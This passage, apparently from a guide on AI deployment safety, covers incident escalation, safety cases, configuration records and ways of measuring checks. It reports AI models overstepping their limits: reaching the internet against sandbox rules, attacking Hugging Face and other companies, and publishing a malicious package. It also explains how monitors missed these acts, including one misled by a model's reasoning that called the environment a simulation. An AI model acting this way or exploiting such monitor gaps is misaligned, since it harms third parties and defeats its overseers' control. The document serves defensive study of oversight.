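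### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

The GPT-4o testers' doubts at least reached the people who made the decision. In 2026, some of the warnings before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face did not. OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give this sequence:

| Date | Who saw a warning | What they saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
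| Late May | An internal team | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | Security responders | Suspicious network activity, which they linked to a cyber evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Incident responders | Unauthorised administrator access to a shared server | They took the server offline and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
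| July 19 | Security responders | Unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, six days after the attack had ended |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed warnings and failed to act on them. These failures need different remedies. The May observation did not reach the people who later needed it, so the company needed a way to pass it on. On June 27 the responders had the information, but the on-call staff judged it didn't justify a stop, so the company needed a clearer rule for when to stop.

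OpenAI has not explained that judgment. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the security specialist Jake Williams, who calls the failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". This charge is hard to judge without knowing what instructions the on-call staff had. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the post it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

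The restart on July 7 resembles a mistake that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described. If investigators consider only technical flaws and individual failures, the organisation fixes the flaw, retrains or replaces someone, and wrongly believes it has solved the underlying problem. OpenAI's responders repaired the server before the company understood why its models were communicating and going online, and the models regained internet access on July 8.

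### Who can stop a run and who can restart it

OpenAI is now defining which behaviours require escalation, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, notify outsiders or approve a restart. For the most severe automated alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds.

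Under the new rule, an unexplained severe alert is enough to stop a run, whereas on June 27 the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a stop could take about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the models took several hours to get from their first Hugging Face server to administrator access across multiple clusters. But the rule helps only if a monitor raises the alert, and OpenAI had not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it had improved them using hindsight from the incident.

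Staff shouldn't have to be certain of an attack before they pause an evaluation. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 and an attack on an outside company costs $5 million. If a pause would prevent the attack, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 percent. Most pauses at that threshold will turn out to be unnecessary, so managers shouldn't blame staff for false alarms, or staff will wait until they are sure.

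Stopping should also require fewer people than starting. At the hospital, anyone on duty should be able to stop the assistant alone, while a restart needs the chief pharmacist's approval and new evidence:

| Reason for stopping | Who can stop the assistant | Evidence needed before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| An excessive dose produces no warning | Any doctor, nurse or pharmacist | An engineer has found the cause, and the same order now produces a warning |
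| The classifier stops working | The pharmacist on duty or the host's engineer | A dangerous test order produces an alert |
| Nobody answers an alert within ten minutes | The night manager | A test alert at the same hour gets an answer |

Stopping the assistant also removes its warnings, so the pharmacists have to check orders by hand until it is running again. If the hospital doesn't have enough pharmacists at night to do this, staff may hesitate to use their authority to stop it.

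The evidence for a restart should address the original failure. After one of its models took misaligned actions during internal use, OpenAI replayed a small set of those situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept a significant number of workloads paused until they met its new security requirements. Waiting until requirements are met is safer than setting a restart date, which can arrive before the repairs are finished.

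### Safety cases

A *safety case* tries to explain why the whole system is safe enough to launch, which four accurate sign-offs don't do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. One way to write a safety case is to start with a claim about the harm, divide that claim into smaller ones, and attach evidence to each. For the hospital, the main claim could be that whenever a doctor orders an overdose, either a warning appears or a pharmacist responds within ten minutes.

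| Smaller claim | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant warns about doses above the limit | 50 worked cases; limits compared with the handbook; the 250-microgram test order | Integrator and hospital |
| Dangerous orders trigger an alert | Scores for test orders; the threshold compared with the score scale | Developer and integrator |
| A pharmacist responds at any hour | A test message sent during the day | Host |
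| No single error defeats both the warning and the alert | None | Nobody |

The evidence for the third claim covers only part of the day, the same gap that the sign-offs exposed. The last claim is new because it concerns how the two safeguards work together. Suppose the warning fails for 2 percent of overdoses and the alert for 5 percent. If the failures were independent, both would fail for 0.1 percent. But if one overdose in 200 results from a wrong patient weight that causes errors in both the calculator and the classifier, both safeguards fail for at least 0.5 percent.

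OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation for any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, to continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it expects that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They recommend tamper-proof storage of agents' transcripts and an alert system that can pause a run automatically. They don't apply to deployment, so the hospital would have to adapt the idea. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases.

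An author who sets out to show that a system is safe can nearly always find some evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, but they consider this risk of confirmation bias credible. The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 is a serious example. The accident report identified the use of safety cases as a major contributor, according to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. The accident report described a "culture of paper safety" that came at the expense of real safety.

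A safety case for OpenAI's cyber evaluations could have had the same weakness. The company had tested and validated its sandbox before the Hugging Face incident, so an author writing in June could truthfully have cited those tests. The observations from late May would have undermined the argument, but only if the author had known about them.

A safety case therefore needs a section for contrary evidence, and someone other than its author should write it. At the hospital, a pharmacist from outside the project could spend a day arguing that an overdose will get through unnoticed. The author would have to answer each point with evidence or have the system changed. Before the tests, the author should also write down which results would postpone the launch.

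The person who accepts the safety case should have nothing to lose from a delay. This is hard to arrange when a company judges its own case while competing with others. OpenAI's leaders have proposed common standards that would require companies to show adequate safeguards before their models pass a set level of capability. They argue that cautious companies would then not be at a competitive disadvantage. But the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

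## Keeping a checked configuration from changing unchecked

The chief pharmacist's approval applies to the version of the assistant that the parties tested. If the integrator edits the prompt a week later, the hospital is running a system that nobody has approved, and the signed form doesn't show the change.

### Three ways an approval goes stale

A checked configuration can change when one of the parties changes a setting. A supplier can also change something beneath the settings, as when Anthropic introduced infrastructure bugs in 2025 that made some of Claude's answers worse. The world can also change while the settings stay the same. Irregular warns that this can happen when someone registers a domain that matches a fictional company name.

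| What changes | Example at the hospital | How the parties can find out |
|---|---|---|
| A party's setting | The integrator raises the alert threshold to reduce false alarms | Compare the files in use with the approved copies |
| Something a supplier controls | The host moves to a new classifier with a different score scale | Notice from the supplier; version numbers; repeated tests |
| The world | The night pharmacist resigns, and nobody takes over the alerts | An expiry date that forces a new check |

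Comparing files is the easiest of these methods to automate, but it detects only changes to the parties' own settings. For example, the alert address can still match the approved one after the pharmacist leaves, so a comparison would miss the departure.

### What goes into a configuration record

A configuration record has to show what was running at a given time and why people thought it was safe. SC Media's column on testing contracts lists what an evaluator should record for each run: the version of the test environment, the network policy in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other customers shared the environment, the dates, and an identifier for the stored evidence. The record should also include who approved the configuration and when their approval expires.

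After the hospital project has corrected its three errors, its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 7, replacing version 6 |
| In force | From April 2 at 09:00 |
| Change from version 6 | The calculator now returns micrograms instead of milligrams |
| Model and classifier | The exact version identifiers that the host's servers report |
| Prompt | Fingerprint 4c1e…90b7, taken from the text the model receives |
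| Calculator | Release 3.2; output in micrograms |
| Limit table | Fingerprint a7d2…31fe; micrograms; this year's drug handbook |
| Alert threshold | 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Alert route | Pharmacy inbox from 08:00 to 18:00; on-call pharmacist's phone at other times |
| Network access | The calculator and the alert service only |
| Users | Role list of April 1; fingerprint 08bb…6d4a |
| Tests | All seven passed on April 1 and 2; results in the project folder |
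| Waivers | None |
| Approved by | Chief pharmacist, on the statements of all four parties |
| Expires | Night-alert test: May 2. Everything else: October 2 |

The entries should be actual values. "Default" or "latest" is a poor entry because a supplier can change what it refers to.

A *fingerprint*, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that a program calculates from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one digit of one drug limit gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A program at the hospital can therefore recalculate the fingerprints every hour from the files on the running servers and warn the chief pharmacist if one doesn't match the record.

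A mismatch shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters, since even an extra space changes the fingerprint. To see what changed, someone needs the old version. For example, Willison turned Anthropic's published archive of Claude's prompts into a version history so that he could compare the prompts for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The record must also be kept where the people who edit the settings can't alter it. Otherwise, one of them could change a limit and replace the file's fingerprint to match.

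Each run then needs a link to the record. An evaluator can store the version number with every run, and the hospital can add it to the log entry for every order. Suppose the chief pharmacist discovers that version 7 had the wrong limit for one drug. If version 7 was in force for 18 days and the hospital handles 1,000 orders a day, she can narrow her search to 18,000 orders, and then to the orders for that drug.

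SC Media's column describes how this search fails when nobody has prepared for it. The team that ran the test may not be the team that manages the environment, or someone may have changed a configuration without recording which jobs picked up the change. A contractual right to learn which runs were affected is then of little use.

### The changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

In 2025, xAI had to explain three unwanted changes to the instructions for its chatbot Grok. The changes got past the company's checks in different ways.

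In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, which Musk owns, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers missed it. xAI then removed the line. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, but it was users who caught the change, after it had gone live.

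On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. Somebody had circumvented the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. As VentureBeat points out, xAI did not explain how the change had got through, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the new checks would stop another one.

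Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relays xAI's explanation that the July failure started when an update to upstream code, rather than an edit to the prompt, unexpectedly brought back old instructions on the night of July 7. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

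The published prompts didn't help outsiders find the July fault. Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”* (2026), notes that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI updated that collection by hand, and a record can't establish what was running if it depends on someone remembering to copy a file. Willison recommended that the collection update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

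A reviewer who reads only the prompt file could also miss a change like the one in July, because other code can add instructions later. The program therefore computes the fingerprint in the hospital's record from the finished text the model receives. That text includes details that vary, such as the date and the doctor's order, so the program has to use the same test values for them each time.

It is unclear how far xAI had kept its May promises by July. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, US lawmakers asked the company which checks it had put in place. In August, according to Jewish Insider, xAI told a group of lawmakers that the July posts came from an "unintended update" and were "a bug, plain and simple". A bug in upstream code could get past even a strict rule about who may edit the prompt, so xAI may have kept its promises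 and still had the bug it described.

Even a perfect record of the prompt would leave some changes unexplained. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as further training of the model. Grok also searches the web, so different search results could have contributed. A record that included the model version would at least have narrowed down the cause.

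Customers often can't see a supplier's prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, published the system prompts of their leading chatbots. Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to its API, which an integrator would normally use. The hospital project therefore needs a contract that requires notice of changes.

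### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Reviewed changes can do harm too. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Evidence in its favour before release | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Tests showed slightly less intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks | Users found the tool less intelligent |
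| Old reasoning deleted once from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | It passed human and automated code reviews, end-to-end tests and internal use | A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of internal testing found no decline | A broader set of tests later found a 3 percent drop in one evaluation |

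Anthropic attributes the three problems to separate causes, not to harmless changes that became harmful together. The length limit was introduced after the other two problems were over. The overlap mainly made diagnosis harder, because the changes affected different users at different times and the result looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic writes that the length limit hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but it doesn't identify those changes or say how much they contributed.

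The deletion bug is the better example of a joint condition because it arose where Claude Code, the API and the model's stored reasoning interact. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a short end-to-end test would never trigger it. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested versions meant for the public. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and the other code it needed for context, but Opus 4.6 did not.

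The effort setting shows why a record should contain actual values. On March 4, a customer who had never chosen an effort level would have gone from high to medium effort without editing any file. The model's name stayed the same, so a record that listed only the model would have shown no change.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the problems and argues that developers need information during an incident. "Silence" is too strong for the effort change, since Anthropic had announced it inside the product. But users whose assistant was forgetful in late March had no such notice. Anthropic now plans to test every prompt change to Claude Code on each model, measure the effect of individual lines, and release riskier changes gradually after a waiting period.

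### Making a change

Repeating every check after every edit would take so long that people would avoid making useful changes, or make them without telling anyone. The parties can limit the work as follows:

1. The person proposing the change writes down the old and new values and finds every row of the coverage table that depends on them.
2. They notify each party whose written assumptions rely on the old value, and wait for an answer.
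3. The parties repeat the tests for those rows, plus a short set of tests that they run after every change.
4. The accountable owners approve the results, and the project starts a new version of the record.
5. Tests that nobody repeated keep their old expiry dates.

Suppose the developer announces a new classifier whose scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows that the threshold depends on the score scale, so the developer notifies the integrator, who changes the threshold from 0.85 to 85. The host confirms which classifier is running, and the developer scores its dangerous test orders again. The staff then repeat the 2-milligram order that should trigger an alert and check that the assistant still reacts properly when the classifier stops. They don't need to test the off switch or the nurses' permissions again.

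This depends on the table showing what the change affects, and the people who updated Grok's upstream code evidently didn't expect the update to bring back old instructions. The short set of tests gives some protection against such surprises. At the hospital, the tests could be the 250-microgram order, which should produce a warning, and one dangerous order, which should produce an alert.

Expiry dates deal with changes that nobody announces. If a condition fails at a random time between two checks, it stays broken for half the interval on average. A gap in the rota would therefore stay open for an average of about 15 days if the night alert is tested monthly, or three to four days if it is tested weekly. The hospital should choose the interval by how quickly the condition is likely to change and how much harm a gap could do. Some checks are better tied to an event than to a date. For example,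 the hospital could check the limits whenever a new edition of the drug handbook comes out.

When an approval expires, the owner has to repeat the check or get a waiver. Changing the date on the form isn't a check.

### Strict control and fast corrections

Slow change control can itself cause harm. A faulty prompt or threshold may need correcting within hours, and the fault remains in place during review.

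Suppose a fault suppresses the warning for one excessive order a day. A full review of the correction takes two days, so waiting for it means two more missed warnings. Suppose also that one quick correction in ten introduces a new, equally bad fault that the review would catch.

| Time before staff notice the new fault | Average missed warnings if they skip the review | Missed warnings if they wait |
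|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 2 |
| 30 days | 3 | 2 |

Skipping the review is much better than waiting for it if a bad correction would be obvious the next day, but worse if it could stay hidden for a month. The hospital can often avoid the choice by switching the assistant off and having pharmacists check orders by hand until the review is done. This takes more of their time, but every order is still checked.

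Restoring the last approved version is usually safer than writing a new correction under pressure, because the parties have already tested it. They still need to check what else has changed since they approved it. If the integrator restores version 6, the calculator returns milligrams again and the assistant stops warning about most overdoses.

For cases where neither option works, the hospital needs an emergency route:

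- Two people approve the change, and at least one of them did not write it.
- They change as little as possible and record the old value, the new value and the reason before it goes live.
- They run the short set of tests immediately.
- Someone who wasn't involved reviews the change on the next working day, and the parties complete the affected tests within three days.
- If they miss that deadline, orders go to manual checking until they finish.

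The last rule is safer than automatically undoing the change, which could bring back the original fault.

A second person's check matters most when everyone is in a hurry. eWeek reports that the employee behind Grok's February change had seen negative posts on X and thought the new line would help. An AI assistant can make hasty changes even easier. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, an employee followed an AI agent's incorrect technical advice, which gave engineers unauthorised access to sensitive data for almost two hours. A Meta spokesperson said that other checks by the employee would have prevented it.

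Quick corrections also tend to need further correction. A week after the antisemitic posts, xAI told Grok to disregard stated beliefs of Musk and xAI and to give its own view if asked about them. xAI also told Grok not to search the web for questions about its identity, and later added "even when asked" to that instruction. Fast edits may be reasonable for a chatbot if someone watches the results closely, but they would be a bad way to correct dose limits, where mistakes are harder to see.

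More time doesn't necessarily make a review better. Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks without finding a problem, then found one with a broader set of tests. In a safety-critical setting, the parties should therefore require the tests that could reveal the harm, and no more signatures or waiting days than those tests need.

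## Finding errors that got through and measuring the checks

Even a careful project will probably launch with some configuration errors, so the parties need a way to find them afterwards. They also need to know how well their checks work, because a full coverage table shows only that somebody is responsible for each check.

### Why an absence of reports says little

Suppose the hospital's assistant has run for a year and nobody has reported a missing warning. The assistant may be working well, or staff may have overlooked failures or not reported them. If 20 overdoses went through without a warning, and staff noticed 5 percent of such failures and reported half of those, the chance of no reports at all would still be 60 percent.

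Outsiders may not notice either. After its first search, Anthropic tried to contact the organisations its models had broken into, and the two it reached had not detected the activity. Laws that require companies to report incidents don't solve this problem because, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out, these duties begin only when a company knows about an incident.

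A search that finds no errors is better evidence than a lack of reported errors, but its value depends on how thorough it was. METR (2026) wrote on August 31 that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. To judge that result, a reader would need to know how many runs METR scanned, how it chose them, and how often its method misses a real case.

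Even a reviewer who catches every error in a small sample can't rule out rare errors elsewhere. If a pharmacist rechecks 1,000 random orders and finds no missing warnings, the true rate could still be about 0.3 percent, because a rate that high would produce a clean sample 5 percent of the time. At 1,000 orders a day, that would be about three missing warnings daily.

### How many transcripts a reviewer has to read

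Irregular reported that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations. Random sampling is a slow way to find a case that rare. The table shows the chance that a sample includes at least one case if the rate is 1 in 10,000 and if it is 1 in 100,000.

| Transcripts read | Chance of including a case at 1 in 10,000 | Chance at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
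| 30,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 46,000 | 99% | 37% |

These figures assume the reviewer recognises every case. A reviewer who recognises only 70 percent of them needs about 43,000 transcripts instead of 30,000. Skimming only the first fifty turns of each transcript wouldn't work, because the incidents usually came much later.

Finding every case is much harder than finding one. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. If those were the only six, a reviewer would have to read about 55,000 randomly chosen runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. For the same chance of seeing all six, they would have to read about 139,800, or 99 percent of the total. Reading a sample can therefore be enough to detect a problem, but anyone who has to notify every victim needs to search all the runs.

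Automatic monitors can read everything, but in cyber evaluations they raise many false alarms because attacking is the model's task. Irregular writes that existing monitoring tools flag most of a model's legitimate offensive actions. Even a much better monitor, one that flagged every real attack and only 1 percent of harmless runs, would create a lot of work. In 30,000 runs with three real attacks, it would raise about 303 flags, 300 of them false.

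The people who review these flags can also make mistakes. When Anthropic monitored its training environments for flaws, human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The monitor and the reviewer therefore need to be measured together. If a monitor flags 90 percent of real cases and the reviewer wrongly dismisses a fifth of those flags, the whole check catches 72 percent.

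When CAISI searched its evaluation transcripts for cheating, it started with deliberately "overzealous" AI reviewers that applied simple criteria, such as flagging any internet search. Its staff then read the flagged cases and refined the criteria. CAISI chose this order because removing false alarms later is easier than discovering that a whole type of behaviour is missing. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them each task's intended solution, since they could then detect when a model had done something else.

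### Anthropic's three searches

Anthropic's search for incidents like these went through three rounds, which Anthropic described in September.

| Search | What it covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | AI agents searched the transcripts | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August 2026 | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | A scan of that set | A fourth incident, from January |
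| After the fourth incident | About 481 million transcripts, including many non-cyber evaluations and training environments | A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses; Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

Anthropic found the missed set of transcripts by accident while compiling material for METR, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic attributes the miss to relying on an AI search, which it chose because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. It doesn't explain why the search missed this set.

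The January run was most likely never among the 141,006. If so, a better reviewer wouldn't have helped, because nobody gave the reviewer the right transcript. Anthropic had searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the incidents happened because people were wrong about internet access, so Anthropic's belief about it was a poor guide to which runs to search.

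It would have been safer to start with every run in any environment that Irregular had built. The January run took place in the same environment as the other three incidents, and the model reached the internet by the same route as Anthropic's internal research model. Once an engineer has found one faulty run, the search should cover everything that shares its supplier, environment or network settings, whatever access the documents describe. A configuration record lets the engineer list these items.

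The list also needs a check against a second source. Suppose an evaluator has 5,050 transcripts, but its billing records show 5,200 runs. Somebody has to account for the other 150 before anyone can say that the search covered everything.

The third search was much broader, but its first stage discarded about 98 percent of the transcripts and would have discarded any case that showed none of the expected signs. Reading a sample of the discarded transcripts would provide only limited reassurance. If reviewers read 30,000 of them and found no cases, the rate of missed cases could still be 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 cases among the 472 million discarded.

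This search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A method that catches 47 percent of incidents would find all four about 5 percent of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after studying those incidents, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Planted errors

The quality of a check is its *catch rate*, the share of errors present that it finds. Nobody knows how many errors are present, so one way to estimate the catch rate is to plant some and count how many the checkers find.

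Radiotherapy departments have tested this method. Before a patient's first treatment, a physicist reviews the plan for where the radiation will go and how strong it will be. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, made six mock patient charts containing 17 errors, chosen from records of real incidents for their frequency and severity. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a normal treatment. They caught 67 percent of the errors overall (confidence interval 58 to 75 percent).

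| Planted error | Caught | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong aiming point in the reference image | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose different from the prescribed dose | 92% | 67–99% |
| Wrong aiming point in the planning system | 38% | 18–64% |
| Plan made from the wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

The separate results for each error are more useful than the average. A department that knew only that its review caught 67 percent of errors might add a second physicist, who could miss the wrong scan in the same way. With the separate results, it would instead look for another way to confirm the scan.

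Planted errors can also give a rough count of the real ones. Suppose the hospital plants 20 wrong limits in a copy of the limit table, and a pharmacist finds 16 of them along with 12 real errors. She has caught 80 percent of the planted errors. If the real ones are equally hard to find, there are about 12 / 0.8 = 15 of them, so about three are still in the table.

Planting errors in a safety-critical configuration is itself dangerous, so the hospital needs some precautions:

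- The errors go into a separate copy that has no connection to real patients.
- Someone who isn't checking keeps a list of them, and deletes the copy when the test is over.
- Before the next launch, a program compares the fingerprints of the live files with the configuration record, in case somebody has installed the wrong copy.
- The checkers know that tests happen, but not when.
- The errors include missing settings and broken joint conditions as well as wrong numbers.
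- Managers use the results to improve the check, and don't punish people for what they missed.

A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. A checker who finds 18 out of 20 has a measured catch rate of 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 70 to 97 percent. The hospital can narrow this range by repeating the test every few months and combining the results, as long as the check hasn't changed.

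An evaluator could test its start-of-run connection check by opening a route to a server it owns, with no model running, and seeing whether the check blocks the run. It could also test a transcript search with a planted case. Anthropic has published the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, so another laboratory could add a copy to its own transcripts and see whether its search finds it. The copy would need different names and addresses, because an AI reviewer might otherwise recognise the incident.

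Planted errors are also useful for practice. *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, explains that a physicist may check several real plans before meeting a significant problem, so the association has made mock charts to practice on. Configuration checkers probably have the same difficulty, especially once most settings are right.

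### Past incidents replayed against each check

Another way to measure checks is to go through past incidents and ask which checks could have caught each one. This uses errors that actually happened, whereas planted errors come from someone's idea of what might go wrong.

Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012), in *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, studied incident reports from two radiotherapy clinics. Staff reported 4,407 incidents between 2007 and 2010, none of which harmed a patient. The researchers compared each of the 292 potentially most serious incidents with 15 common checks.

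| Check | Share of serious incidents it could detect |
|---|---|
| Physicist's review of the plan before treatment | 63% |
| Each of the other 14 checks | Under 50% |
| The best combination of seven checks | 97% |
| More than seven checks | No further improvement |

A well-chosen combination of seven checks could detect about 97 percent of the incidents, far more than any single check. Adding an eighth did not help because none of the 15 checks could detect the remaining 3 percent, about nine incidents. Some popular checks, including a test of complex treatment plans before the first session, added little to what the other checks could detect in these data.

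However, 97 percent is the share of incidents that the checks could have detected if everybody had done them perfectly. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, measured how far practice falls short of perfect checking. They examined 356 potentially serious near misses that had arisen before the physicist's review. The review caught, or could have caught, 180 of them (51 percent). Of those 180, 125 went through the review, and the physicists caught 47 of those 125 (38 percent).

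If those 125 are typical, the review catches about 19 percent of all the errors that reach it, because it can detect half of them and catches 38 percent of that half. Catching more of the errors that a check can detect takes a better method, such as software, and catching the rest takes another check. Gopan and colleagues estimated that software could detect 29 percent of the near misses in their hospital's records.

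The same reasoning reduces Ford and colleagues' figure. On average, four of their 15 checks could detect a serious incident. If each of the four caught 38 percent of what it could detect, and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 85 percent. Checkers often miss the same errors, so the real figure would probably be lower.

Physicists caught 67 percent of the errors planted in the 2018 study but only 38 percent of the near misses in this one. They may have been more alert during an experiment, and the two studies also used different mixes of errors. The incident records may leave out errors that a physicist quietly corrected, which makes the review look less effective than it is, but they also leave out errors that nobody noticed, which has the opposite effect.

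The measured detection rate also depends on which incidents are used. In the 2016 study, the same review could have detected 81 percent of the 81 incidents from an international database, compared with 51 percent of the other set of incidents. A hospital should therefore replay its own incidents if it has enough of them, and treat figures from elsewhere as a rough guide.

Results varied widely when Anthropic replayed its first three incidents against several of its monitors, including the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode and an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

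| Incident | Actions the automatic-mode classifier would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a matching name | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Research model breaks into a company | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model had written about the harm |

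The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning, which contained repeated statements that the environment was a simulation. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the model's actions, the flag rate rose to about 50 percent. An explanation from the system under review can hide an error, as a misleading comment can in code.

According to Anthropic, the automatic-mode classifier did badly on the third incident for a different reason. The run looked like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier's instructions were not to block intended exercises. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, but they also flagged many harmless turns before the models reached the internet. A replay should therefore include ordinary runs, so that a monitor can't get a perfect score by flagging everything.

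Anthropic also reports that its newest monitors catch these incidents reliably. Engineers built the monitors after the incidents, so this result is weak evidence of how they would handle a different attack. A fairer test would measure a monitor only on incidents that engineers didn't use to build it. People who replay old incidents by hand need a similar precaution. Someone who already knows what the error was can easily decide that a check "would have caught" it, so the best replay gives the original files to a checker who doesn't know what happened.

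### Overlap between two checkers

Two people who check the same files independently can estimate how many errors they both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one pharmacist finds 12 wrong limits and another finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second pharmacist found six of the first one's 12, so she seems to catch about half of the errors. Her 10 errors should then be about half of all the errors, which makes 20 in total. In general:

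estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

For the pharmacists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 errors. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain unfound. The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If both pharmacists had found the same four errors instead of six, the estimated total would be 30, and with eight it would be 15.

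The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that the two checkers miss errors independently. When some errors are hard for both to find, the estimate is too low. For example, suppose there are 20 easy errors, which each pharmacist has an 80 percent chance of catching, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10 percent chance of catching. On average, each pharmacist finds 18 errors, 13 of which the other also finds. The formula gives 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25 errors. Together the pharmacists have found 23, so they would expect about two more, but 17 remain.

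This happens because the easy errors appear on both lists, and the large overlap makes the checkers look better than they are. A primed check makes the problem worse. If the second pharmacist looks at the first one's list, agrees with all 12 errors and adds none, the formula gives a total of 12 × 12 / 12 = 12 errors, so none appear to remain.

Errors that neither person was looking for have no effect on the estimate. For example, two pharmacists who check the limits against the handbook can't estimate how many alerts go to an unattended inbox.

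When both checkers use the same method, the estimate of remaining errors is best read as a minimum, so an estimate of zero isn't a good reason to stop looking. When their methods are very different, the estimate may be too high, because each checker finds errors that the other can't and their findings overlap little.

### Changing the coverage table

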